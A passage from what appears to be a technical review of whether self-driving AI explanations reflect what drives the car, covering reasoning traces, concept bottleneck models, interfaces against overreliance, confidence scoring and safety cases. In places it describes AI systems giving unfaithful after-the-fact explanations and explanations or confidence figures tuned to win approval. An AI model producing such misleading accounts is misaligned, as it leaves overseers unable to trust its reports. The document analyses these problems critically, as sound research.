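If each sample independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97% when $p$ is one half but only 23% when $p$ is 5%. Wu and colleagues found that their method's advantage over other methods grew with more training data, because a stronger model generates better candidates.

The method relies on a correct written plan. This was reasonable for the robot, because on familiar tasks in one dataset its plans were always correct and most failures came from its movements. Driving models are less dependable, since Alpamayo-1.5 described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. If a driving model wrongly wrote that the road was clear, a check that enforced the text would reject the paths that braked for a pedestrian.

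In a car, a mismatch between the caption and the planned path should count as a sign that one of them is wrong. The car could sample again, switch to a cautious fallback, or rewrite the caption to fit the path. Rewriting keeps the caption accurate about what the car will do, but makes it an explanation written after the path was chosen.

False rejections are another problem. Suppose a car used Pinocchio's fourth check on its own planner, and the check correctly classified 88% of matching paths and 88% of mismatched ones, in line with its measured accuracy. Going by the German results, about 175 of every 1,000 paths would not match the stated manoeuvre. The check would catch 154 of these and miss 21, and it would also reject 99 matching paths. A simple rule, such as requiring the planned speed to reach zero when the manoeuvre is "stop", should make fewer mistakes, but it covers only claims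 that a programmer can turn into numbers.

Time is another constraint. Wu and colleagues could predict outcomes by running copies of their simulated kitchen, but a car would have to predict what everyone else on the street will do, several times over, before each decision. Even a perfect check would verify only the stated action. It would pass "slowing for the pedestrian" whenever the car slowed, even if the pedestrian wasn't the reason.

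### Deciding through concepts that people can read

A concept bottleneck model is one way to tie the displayed reason to the action. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as making predictions through intermediate concepts that people can ideally understand. A driving model might first score "pedestrian ahead" and "wet road", then use those scores to decide whether to brake.

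CW-Net, the system from MIT and Motional, adds such a stage to an existing planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, explain how it works. The planner generates 146 candidate paths and computes an internal summary $\mathbf{z}_i$ of each path in its surroundings. In the original planner, a final layer turned each summary into a score for how closely the path resembled human driving. The researchers replaced that layer with a concept classifier $C$ and a new scoring layer $R'$. The car takes the path with the highest score:

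$$\hat{\tau} = \underset{\tau_i}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; R'\bigl(C(\mathbf{z}_i)\bigr)$$

$C$ was trained to recognise 8 or 10 labelled concepts, depending on the dataset, and $R'$ was trained to pick the same paths as the original planner. The rest of the network was not changed. In simulation, the driving differed from the original's by less than 1%.

Since $R'$ receives only the concept scores, the explanation in this design comes from the part of the planner that decides. Tomov, one of the developers, makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. When the team ran the system on a real car, that was true in only one of the four settings.

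| Test | What controlled the car | Did the displayed concepts feed that decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping before a passenger pickup zone | The original planner | No, a separate classifier produced them alongside |
| Stopping next to a traffic cone | CW-Net | Yes |
| Stopping for a cyclist | The emergency brake | No, they fed only the planner, whose path the brake overrode |
| Public roads in Las Vegas | A human driver | No, CW-Net ran in the background |

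The display was still useful in the other settings. At the pickup zone, the safety driver thought the zone itself was making the car stop, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off again, which supported the display's after-the-fact explanation. With the cyclist, the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and the researchers later found that nobody had set up the planner to receive information about cyclists. The display had exposed this gap in the planner, but it didn't show that another system would do the braking.

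### What can leak through the concepts

The design guarantees that the displayed number affects the planner's choice, but the number may not measure the concept named in its label. On data held back from training, the concept classifier was right on average only 23% of the time when it reported that a concept was present. Kenny and colleagues see some value in such errors, because a concept that the network can't separate may reveal why the car fails. When the car stopped at the cone, the explanation correctly gave the planner's reason, a stopped vehicle, even though no such vehicle was there. But an operator can't tell that situation from one in which the score responds to something other than stopped vehicles.

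The driving barely changed even though the classifier was wrong so often, which would be surprising if the scoring layer used the concepts only in their labelled sense. Information leakage, which MIT News described in other concept models, could explain this. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 256 situations, while eight decimal scores can distinguish far more. A cyclist score of 0.31 instead of 0.32 might carry useful information about the shape of the path. Training may encourage such leakage, because the developers trained the classifier and the scoring layer together and rewarded them for reproducing the original planner's choices.

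A more innocent explanation is also possible. Five of the eight concepts in the first dataset describe the car's own movement: left, right, straight, stop and slow. The classifier predicted some of these well, and the planner may rely mostly on them to choose a path. In that case little information would be leaking, but the planner would mainly be choosing a path based on what the car is about to do, which doesn't explain why the car should do it.

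Kenny and colleagues do not report a test for leakage. One test would be to round every score to yes or no and see whether the driving changes. Another would be to set the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero at the cone and see whether the car still stops. Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory, but it did not change the concept's score directly.

The display also leaves out how the chosen path compared with the alternatives. The planner chooses among 146 paths, but the driver sees the concept scores only for the chosen one. If "close to pedestrian" scores 90% for every candidate, it may have contributed little to the choice, however prominent it looks on the screen. Showing which concepts separated the chosen path from the runner-up would come closer to explaining the decision.

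*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that when a model bases its decisions on concepts, human experts can correct a mistaken concept while the model is in use, which is an advantage over free text. But these models learn from correlations in their data, so even a correct concept can lead to a bad decision if the two were linked only by coincidence in the training set.

The evidence that CW-Net helps people is encouraging but uneven. In an online study that replayed the test-track events, the explanations improved understanding for 27 of 30 members of the public and 8 of 9 Motional staff. A second study showed 99 people the Las Vegas recordings, about half with concept scores and the rest with speed and steering. In surprising situations, the concept group scored about 1.0 standard deviation higher on understanding why the car acted and 0.6 higher on predicting what it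 would do next. But a human had been driving, and the researchers had picked moments that resembled the planner's mistakes, so the "right" answers couldn't come from what actually controlled the car. In unsurprising situations, the concept group scored 0.5 standard deviations lower on understanding why the car acted, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

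A concept bottleneck also needs a lot of labelled data (500,000 scenarios for one version and 3 million for the other), and it can only express the concepts on its list. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers describe the system on their project page as a proof of concept and acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

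### Boxes and paths instead of sentences

Free text describes driving indirectly. Tang and colleagues point out that "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" differ widely in meaning, but both objects require the same manoeuvre if they block the lane. A sentence also doesn't preserve distances or the exact shape of a lane. Their September 2026 survey describes a shift towards intermediate steps that are closer to the action, such as object outlines, rough sketches of a path, or predictions of the scene a few seconds ahead.

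If a car displays the path that its controller is about to follow, the display matches the action by design, unless an emergency system takes over. This ties the display to the action as closely as possible, but it shows only what the car will do. A passenger who sees the path end before a crossing knows that the car will stop but has to guess why.

A marked object can be part of the reason for an action, provided that the planner uses the mark. Tang and colleagues classify methods by the form in which the next stage receives the intermediate step. If the planner receives a pedestrian's position as a box, it uses the box to decide what to do. But if a separate module draws the box while the planner works from the raw images, the box only annotates the image, as a caption would, and can be as misleading as a highlight from a saliency map.

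Boxes also make the intervention test easier to interpret. When researchers change "keep speed" to "yield" in written reasoning, nobody can say exactly how far the path should move. But if a car plans to stop 3 m short of a pedestrian, and an engineer moves the pedestrian's box 5 m further down the road, the stopping point should also move about 5 m. If it doesn't move, the planner is getting the pedestrian's position from somewhere other than the box.

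Predicted scenes are harder to judge. The planner can generate a convincing picture of the street two seconds from now but get the one distance that matters for braking wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore want evidence that such predictions improve the driving as well as look realistic. An operator would face the same difficulty, because a realistic prediction can seem plausible even when it is wrong, much as a fluent sentence can.

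Some representations closer to the action can't serve as displays because people can't read them. OneVL, one of the systems in the survey, replaces its written reasoning with six internal vectors. It took about a third less time than a version that wrote its reasoning out (4.46 seconds against 6.58) and scored slightly higher on a planning benchmark (88.84 against 88.29). A developer who wants both the speed and a display would need a second module to translate the vectors, and would then have to show that the translation is faithful.

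Boxes and paths also can't express every reason. An outline around a cyclist doesn't show whether the car is giving way because the cyclist has priority or because the car predicts that the cyclist will swerve, and the two reasons call for different responses from a supervisor. An added sentence would distinguish them, but it might not affect the planner's decision even if the box does.

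## Interfaces that lead users to check

Tying a display to the system's action does little good if users accept the display without thinking. Designers have therefore also tried to change how users respond to it, for example by making them think before they see the system's advice or by telling them when to doubt that advice.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think instead of going with a first impression. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a rule requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

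In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of interface on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save and how closely its flavour matched. On a quarter of the questions, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

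Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. People in the forcing designs had to click a button to see the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
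| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but where the AI was wrong, its users still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

Since forcing helped on wrong suggestions and left overall accuracy about the same, it must have reduced accuracy on right ones. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a fifth of the time. If the AI were wrong once in 100 decisions, forcing would be worthwhile only if an error on wrong advice did at least about 26 times as much harm as an error on right advice. That could easily be true when a car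 has failed to detect a pedestrian, but not for most everyday decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their evidence is mainly that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Average trust was slightly lower with the forcing designs (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91), but neither trust nor liking differed significantly. People did find the forcing designs more complex. A manufacturer that chose its interface by user ratings would still tend to choose one that does less to reduce overreliance.

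Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who found the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant change. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient to remove.

These designs are hard to use when people must decide within seconds. A driver cannot wait 30 seconds for advice, and one who has to work out each manoeuvre before seeing the car's plan gains little from the automation. The designs suit decisions that can wait. For example, the supervisor of the convoy vehicle could mark a preferred route before seeing the planner's, and a remote operator could guess why a robotaxi has stopped before reading its explanation. If the operator has several vehicles to watch, the interface could prompt for a guess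 on a random sample of decisions.

### Showing when to doubt the system

People can read a confidence figure quickly, but it protects them only if it drops when the system is wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it does and when it doesn't. They asked 272 people to judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. Four of the five groups had help from a model that was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers picked these cases so that the model's confidence was suitably low for half of its mistakes and too high for the rest.

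One group saw the model's confidence in each answer and scored 82.5%. Another group scored 81.5% after seeing how often the model was right about similar people, which the researchers worked out by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. People who saw only the model's answers scored 79.0%, and people without help scored 78.0%.

The next table shows how each display changed the odds that people accepted an answer, compared with seeing the answer alone. Odds are the number of acceptances for each rejection.

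| Model's answer | Confidence shown | Accuracy on similar people shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 times the odds | 2.2 times |
| Wrong, and the display showed doubt | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Wrong, and the display was overconfident | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

Showing the system's confidence, or its accuracy on similar people, makes users more careful about mistakes the system flags as likely and less careful about those it doesn't flag. A perception system that misses a pedestrian completely may not flag that mistake. In the study, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so neither display significantly changed how often people accepted wrong answers overall. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy on similar people calibrates trust slightly better than showing confidence, but the difference was not significant.

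Displays of uncertainty have the same weakness. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people maps marking which images of handwritten digits two models were uncertain about. Both models had the same stated accuracy, and people trusted the one with fewer uncertain images more. That model was better, because the researchers had trained the other without a standard technique that helps models cope with new data. But an overconfident model would also show few uncertain images.

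Participants who saw the maps reported no more trust or satisfaction than 96 others who saw only accuracy figures. The paper describes their slightly greater mistrust as statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.070 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Citing evidence that users can check

An explanation can also point to something the user can look up. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked with 16 AI systems in two tournaments. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

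Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% rise in appropriate switching, in which teams abandon their own wrong answer. The citations may not have caused the rise, because systems that cited clues may also have been better at answering. One team chose an answer with 80% confidence over another with 95% because the explanation for the first cited the question, and that answer was correct.

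When teams relied on confidence scores to choose an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the systems, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. An operator comparing the confidence scores of two vendors' vehicles would have the same problem.

Citations can also be gamed. The best predictors of a correct answer included whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Teams were more influenced by surface features, such as quotation marks and wording similar to the question's. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked among the best predictors of both correctness and the teams' choices. A developer who trained a system to produce explanations that people accept could therefore get more quotations without better reasoning.

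A citation helps a convoy supervisor only if they follow it up. If the system cites "Sensor 14 raised an alarm at 10:42", the supervisor can check the log to confirm the alarm, but this doesn't confirm that the planner changed its route because of it.

### Systems that estimate their own chances

Machine self-confidence is a system's own estimate of how well it can carry out a task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, explain it with a lighter version of the convoy. A dispatcher decides whether to send out a truck that has to deliver doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them.

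The truck's planner gets 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches the truck, and loses 100 for each time step on the road. Once it has a plan, it simulates the trip many times and records the total points, $z$, for each run. The dispatcher sets the lowest acceptable total, $z^*$. If $z^*$ is 0, the truck has to arrive within ten steps. The score compares the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, $U$, with the average amount by which they fall short, $L$:

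$$U = \mathbb{E}[\max(z - z^*, 0)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}[\max(z^* - z, 0)], \qquad I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all runs. The score $I_O$ goes from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the standard. Suppose the simulations of two routes came out as follows, with $z^*$ at 0:

| Route | Simulated runs | Average total | $U$ | $L$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
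| Short | 80% arrive with 600 points, 20% end at −1,300 | 220 | 480 | 260 | 0.30 |
| Long | 95% arrive with 300 points, 5% end at −1,400 | 215 | 285 | 70 | 0.61 |

The planner would rate the two routes almost equally, because their average totals are nearly the same. But the long route scores twice as high, since much less of its average comes from large gains offsetting large losses. If the dispatcher needed the truck to arrive within eight steps, $z^*$ would be 200 and the scores would fall to 0.03 and 0.09.

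This score is easy to misread as a probability. In one of the paper's examples, a system with an equal chance of gaining 25 points or losing 5 scores 0.67, even though it falls short half the time. Israelsen and colleagues also point out that a moderately positive score can mean either frequent small gains with a rare large loss or frequent small losses with a rare large gain, and a dispatcher would want to know which. If only success or failure matters, a version of the score that ignores the size of gains and losses equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance of success. The short route would then score 0.60 and the long one 0.90.

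The simulations also rely on the planner's model of the world. If the gang's motorcycles are faster than the planner assumes, the simulated results will all be too optimistic. The full framework therefore adds scores for the quality of the planner's search, the accuracy of its model of the world, its fit with what the user wants, and its past record. Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for the outcome and search scores. The model-accuracy score, which should reveal the error about the motorcycles, is still mostly an outline.

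In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), the main practical advantage is that the system computes its own scores, so experts don't have to rate every possible situation in advance. A score computed before departure can go out of date if a road closes halfway through the trip. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) covers self-assessment that changes during the task.

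Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested such reports on people in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022). Each participant worked with a robot that had to reach a goal without falling into a crater, and could drive it or let it drive itself. The researchers varied how capable the robot was and whether it gave an informed report on its own ability. Besides a trust questionnaire, they recorded whether each task ended in success, failure or a decision to abort, and who was in control:

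$$\text{control share} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

Here $a$ counts the actions the robot and the participant each took. If the robot took 30 and the participant 10, the share is 0.5. People who let a poor robot drive into craters also have a high share, so a high share isn't good in itself. If the reports work as intended, the share should rise when the robot reports high confidence and fall when it reports low confidence. Israelsen and colleagues cite earlier work with their framework as evidence of clear benefits.

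### Scoring confidence against outcomes

A supplier can inflate a confidence figure as easily as it can polish a caption, but anyone who records trip outcomes can check the figure against them.

The Brier score is a standard way to make this check. If a system states a probability of success $p$, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ when it succeeds and $p^2$ when it fails. If the true chance is $q$, the average penalty is

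$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The system can affect only the first term, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. If the true chance is 80%, the average penalty is 0.160 for stating 80% and 0.183 for stating 95%. Training on this penalty therefore rewards honest figures, whereas training on users' approval may reward inflated ones.

A confidence figure can be perfectly calibrated on average without helping the operator choose which decisions to check. For example, a system that is right in 950 of 1,000 decisions could display 95% every time. Suppose another system with the same record displays 99% for 900 decisions, of which 9 are wrong, and 59% for the other 100, of which 41 are wrong. Its average penalty is 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the constant figure, so the more useful display also has the better Brier score.

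A supplier could still improve its score by testing mostly on easy routes or by defining success generously. Overconfidence is also hard to detect when failures are rare. If a vehicle displays a 99.9% chance of success on each trip but succeeds only 99.5% of the time, it still has a 37% chance of completing 200 trips without a failure. Operators can also hide the evidence without meaning to. If the dispatcher cancels every trip with a low score, nobody finds out whether those scores were right.

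### Detecting overtrust as it happens

A system could also monitor its user and step in when trust looks too high. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (*CRiDiT*, 2026) built a chatbot that does this and logged 144 steps from 15 people who used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks.

At each step, the software estimated a person's trust in the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 1, based mainly on whether they accepted its answer. It compared this with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, which a researcher adjusted by recording planted faults and improvements. If trust exceeded trustworthiness by more than a set threshold (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), the screen displayed a message to verify the output carefully. The researcher could also secretly add a prompt that made the chatbot correct a fault or explain its answer.

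When the warning was used alone, estimated trust did not change on 21 of 26 steps with overtrust. It also did not change on 19 of 29 steps where the software classified trust as about right and the design called for no warning. The warning therefore seems to have had almost no effect.

Adding a prompt had more effect, but not always in the same direction. Trust rose on 14 of 21 such steps, fell on 5 and did not change on 2. These counts include steps where trust was too low, so some of the rises were desirable.

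Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness on all 6 overtrust steps where the researcher used them, while explanations that only added information narrowed it on 1 of 4. But corrections did this by raising the chatbot's trustworthiness score, supposedly because its answers were better, and not by making people more careful. People's trust also rose on 3 of the 6 steps.

The study is too small to show much about users in general, and the researcher chose when to add prompts rather than adding them at random. The software's estimates were also questionable. It took its starting figure for trustworthiness, 0.925, from a general knowledge benchmark, so it classified all 15 people as trusting too little before they had asked anything. The gap crossed the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, which is far too often for a useful alarm.

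### Measuring what people accept

A more direct way to judge a display is to count how often people accept the system's right outputs and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a team compares two displays:

| Display | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected, out of 950 | Wrong outputs accepted, out of 50 |
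|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 70% | 57 | 35 |
| B | 84% | 20% | 152 | 10 |

Display A would score higher on total acceptance and quite possibly on a trust questionnaire. Display B leads users to accept 25 fewer errors but reject 95 more correct outputs, so it is better if accepting an error does more than 3.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. A questionnaire can miss such differences. In the income experiment, the displays clearly changed which answers people accepted, but the groups' reported trust in the AI's suggestions did not differ significantly.

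Acceptance rates can mislead if people would have made the same mistake without the system. Buçinca and colleagues accounted for this by giving some people the same questions without AI. Gor and colleagues recorded each team's answer before and after it saw the AI's advice. Overall, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of failing to adopt a right AI answer rose to 64.5%.

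Asking users for their own answer before showing them the system's can be a useful measurement even where it is too slow for everyday use. Researchers could freeze a driving simulator, ask the driver what to do next, and then show the car's plan and reasons. Because answering first also makes drivers think, the researchers would also need a second group that drives without interruptions. For that group, rejecting the car's plan should count only if it happens in time to prevent the harm.

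Reliable systems make few mistakes, so researchers have to plant some to measure how often users accept them. If drivers accept 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated acceptance rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 50%. Giving each driver more errors would narrow that range but would also make drivers more suspicious than they would be on the road. It is better to test many drivers with one or two errors each.

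## What displayed reasoning can count for in a safety case

Before a vehicle goes into service, its manufacturer has to show a regulator that the whole system is safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In Israelsen and Ahmed's terms, a safety case is a hard assurance, while displayed reasoning is a soft one, meant for the people who use the system. Some developers now want displayed reasoning to provide both kinds of assurance.

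### Testing the claim that a car yields to pedestrians

The claim "the vehicle yields to pedestrians" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that on city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the car fails to yield to fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who have right of way. The evidence could be a record of test encounters. The argument would have to show that those encounters resemble the ones the car will meet in service, and that the record includes every failure.

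A reasoning trace on its own supports very little of this. If a trace reads "yielding to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", the model has probably detected a pedestrian, since Manalu and colleagues found that driving models stopped citing objects after the researchers erased them from the images. But the claim is about how the car moves, and without a record of the car's speed, even thousands of such traces would not show that it yielded to a single pedestrian.

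An intervention test adds evidence that the reasoning trace affects what the car does. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 recorded scenes in which the car braked for a pedestrian, changes the trace to "keep speed, the lane is clear", and finds that the car no longer brakes in 900 of them. The trace is now much better evidence of why the car brakes. But an incorrect trace would also have stopped the car from braking in those 900 scenes, so the safety case also needs separate evidence that the trace is nearly always right about pedestrians.

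Measurements of the car's path bear on the original claim directly. If the car fails to yield with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 29{,}956$$

The car has to yield about 30,000 times in a row. Reasoning traces do not reduce that number, because what the car did must be measured in each encounter.

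The list of encounters also has to come from a source other than the car's perception. Suppose the car meets 30,000 pedestrians, fails to detect 30 of them and drives on. Its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. But if the developer counts only the encounters the car logged, the record shows 29,970 pedestrians and no failures. The traces wouldn't reveal the failures either, because the car recorded nothing about the people it missed.

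The car's reasons still matter to the argument, because they affect how far a test result carries over to new places. If all 30,000 encounters happened at marked crossings, the car may simply slow down at crossings, and the record would be weak evidence that it would slow for a child who runs out between parked cars. The manufacturer could check this by driving the same crossings when they are empty, which is a better test than relying on the traces, even though all of them mention the pedestrian. If the car slows just as much, the pedestrians were not the reason.

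| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace alone | The model probably registered a pedestrian | Whether the car slowed, and why |
| Trace and a test with edited text | The text influenced the path in those scenes | Pedestrians the text misses, and other influences on the path |
| Independent record of the path | How often the car yielded | Whether it would yield in other kinds of place |
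| Path record, with and without pedestrians | The pedestrians made the difference in those places | Conditions that nobody tested |

### The case for using traces

*Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* (The Next Web) argues that a car that can justify its manoeuvres will be easier for manufacturers to certify and defend, because regulators and courts will want to know why it acted. The article calls this a regulatory strategy as much as a technical one.

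Nvidia says the reasoning traces of Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving VLA it released in August 2026, feed into the validation work of Halos, its safety system for autonomous vehicles. It also says the traces support AI safety in line with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024.

Nvidia's announcement says that the traces support requirements, which is less than meeting them. It does not name the requirements, and it reports no test of whether the traces reflect what produced the path. The model card, Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), is more cautious and says that developers need to do additional testing of both the separate parts and the whole system before they deploy anything built on the model.

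Traces are easier to defend as a way to find faults. Nvidia suggests using them to pick out difficult cases and to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 sudden stops a month, planning faults cause 100 of them, and engineers have time to replay about 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the 100. If the trace mentions an object that isn't in the images in 40% of the stops caused by planning faults and 8% of the others, they can replay those 192 stops instead and find 40.

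This works even if the text had no effect on the braking, because the engineers examine each stop for themselves. But 60 faults remain among the 1,808 stops with unremarkable traces. An unremarkable trace lowers the chance of a fault only from 5% to 3.3%, so the engineers can't use it to close a case.

Using a trace to sort faults by where they began needs more care. If the trace doesn't mention a pedestrian, an engineer is likely to classify the failure as a perception fault, but the planner may have received the pedestrian's position and ignored it. The label can save time as a first guess, but a team that uses it to decide which part of the system to retrain is relying on the trace to be faithful.

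Displayed reasoning can meet a lower standard when it is used to label data. An engineer who wants every clip in which someone steps out from behind a bus needs labels that describe the scene correctly, regardless of what the original driver or planner was responding to. Alpamayo 2 Super can write such labels and draw a box around the object it refers to, which lets a reviewer check the label quickly. By default it also receives the path the car then took, so the reasons it gives are an after-the-fact explanation.

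The quality of these labels is hard to judge from outside Nvidia. The company used its own judge model to score their similarity to experts' labels, and they got 0.652, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose model. Nvidia reports the same two scores for a different task, answering questions about driving scenes, so one pair may be a copying error.

### Which Alpamayo models run in a vehicle

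A reasoning trace can be evidence about a car's decision only if the model that produced it was driving the car, and most of the Alpamayo family is not intended to drive.

| Model | Parameters | Where Nvidia intends it to run |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (first released as Alpamayo-R1) | 10 billion | Cloud |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | Cloud |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | Cloud |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 2 billion | Vehicle |

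In August 2026 Nvidia still described all its published Alpamayo models as cloud models, although it had tested the first one in a car on city streets. Developers train smaller models to imitate the cloud models and put those in the car. Nvidia expected the first production vehicles with such models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

That changed on 10 November, when Nvidia presented Alpamayo 2 Edge. According to Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the model runs on the company's in-vehicle computer and produces a path from camera images in 160 to 190 milliseconds. On 1 December, Nvidia extended the model's intended use to industrial vehicles and several kinds of robot.

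If a developer uses a small model to drive the car and asks Alpamayo 2 Super to explain the recordings, the explanation is one model's opinion of another model's driving. That opinion may be well informed, since the small model learned from Alpamayo 2 Super. But it is still an observer's account, so editing it could not change what the car did.

Alpamayo 2 Edge avoids this problem because it writes its own traces, but it writes them only when needed, to save computing time in routine driving. The log will therefore have no stated reason for many decisions. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, for example, it may treat the scene as routine and drive on without writing a trace. A safety case that cites the traces would need to report how often they are missing, particularly before collisions and near misses.

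Nvidia built AlpaJudge, a model calibrated against human judgments, to score the quality of these traces. It used the scores to select training examples and as training rewards. As with Pinocchio, a high score from a judge that helped to train the model is weak evidence, so an assessor should use a different judge.

### Why a trace cannot settle the cause of an accident

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at dusk, and its log contains the sentence "keep speed, the lane is clear". The cameras or the perception software may have missed the pedestrian, as an investigator might conclude from the log. The model may instead have registered the pedestrian well enough to brake, but written the wrong sentence and followed it, much as Alpamayo-1.5 followed false text that Nguyen and colleagues gave it in simulation. Or the planner may have continued the car's recent motion without using the sentence at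 all.

These explanations call for different repairs. More training images of pedestrians at dusk would help with the first but might do nothing for the third. The logged sentence fits all of them equally well, so the investigator can't use it to choose between them.

To tell them apart, the investigator would have to run the same software on the recorded images and motion, first unchanged and then with the sentence corrected. If the car now brakes, the sentence contributed to the collision. If it doesn't, the investigator can make the pedestrian easier to see, or change the recorded motion, and run the software again. Alpamayo models choose both their words and their paths partly at random, so a second run on the same images can produce a different trace. Nvidia's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super fixes the random seed, the number that determines those choices. A car's log would need to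 store the seed and the exact version of the software, along with the images and motion.

The manufacturer also has an interest in the outcome, and it trained the model that produces the traces and chose what to reward. A sentence such as "pedestrian entered the road without warning" favours the manufacturer, so it deserves less weight than an admission of fault, although an admission can also be wrong about the cause.

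A trace gives an investigator a hypothesis to test. Without one, the investigator often has only a path with no explanation, and nowhere to start. But a court or an insurer that cannot replay the decision may treat the hypothesis as a finding.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and, where applicable, describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

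Article 13 requires systems to be understandable. The word "correct" applies to the instructions, not to each explanation the system produces, and "where applicable" allows systems that explain nothing. The article contains no explicit test of whether an explanation reflects what produced the output.

Under Article 14, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it, and bring it to a safe stop. A lawyer could argue that this implies faithfulness, because nobody can interpret an output correctly from a false account of it. But providers only have to take into account the available interpretation tools and methods, and the popular ones have the weaknesses that Slack, Bilodeau and others found.

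Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The interface experiments support this finding, since cognitive forcing reduced overreliance while Ding and colleagues' warning message had almost no effect. A provider could make operators fully aware of the bias and still leave one of its causes in place, such as a limit of six seconds per decision.

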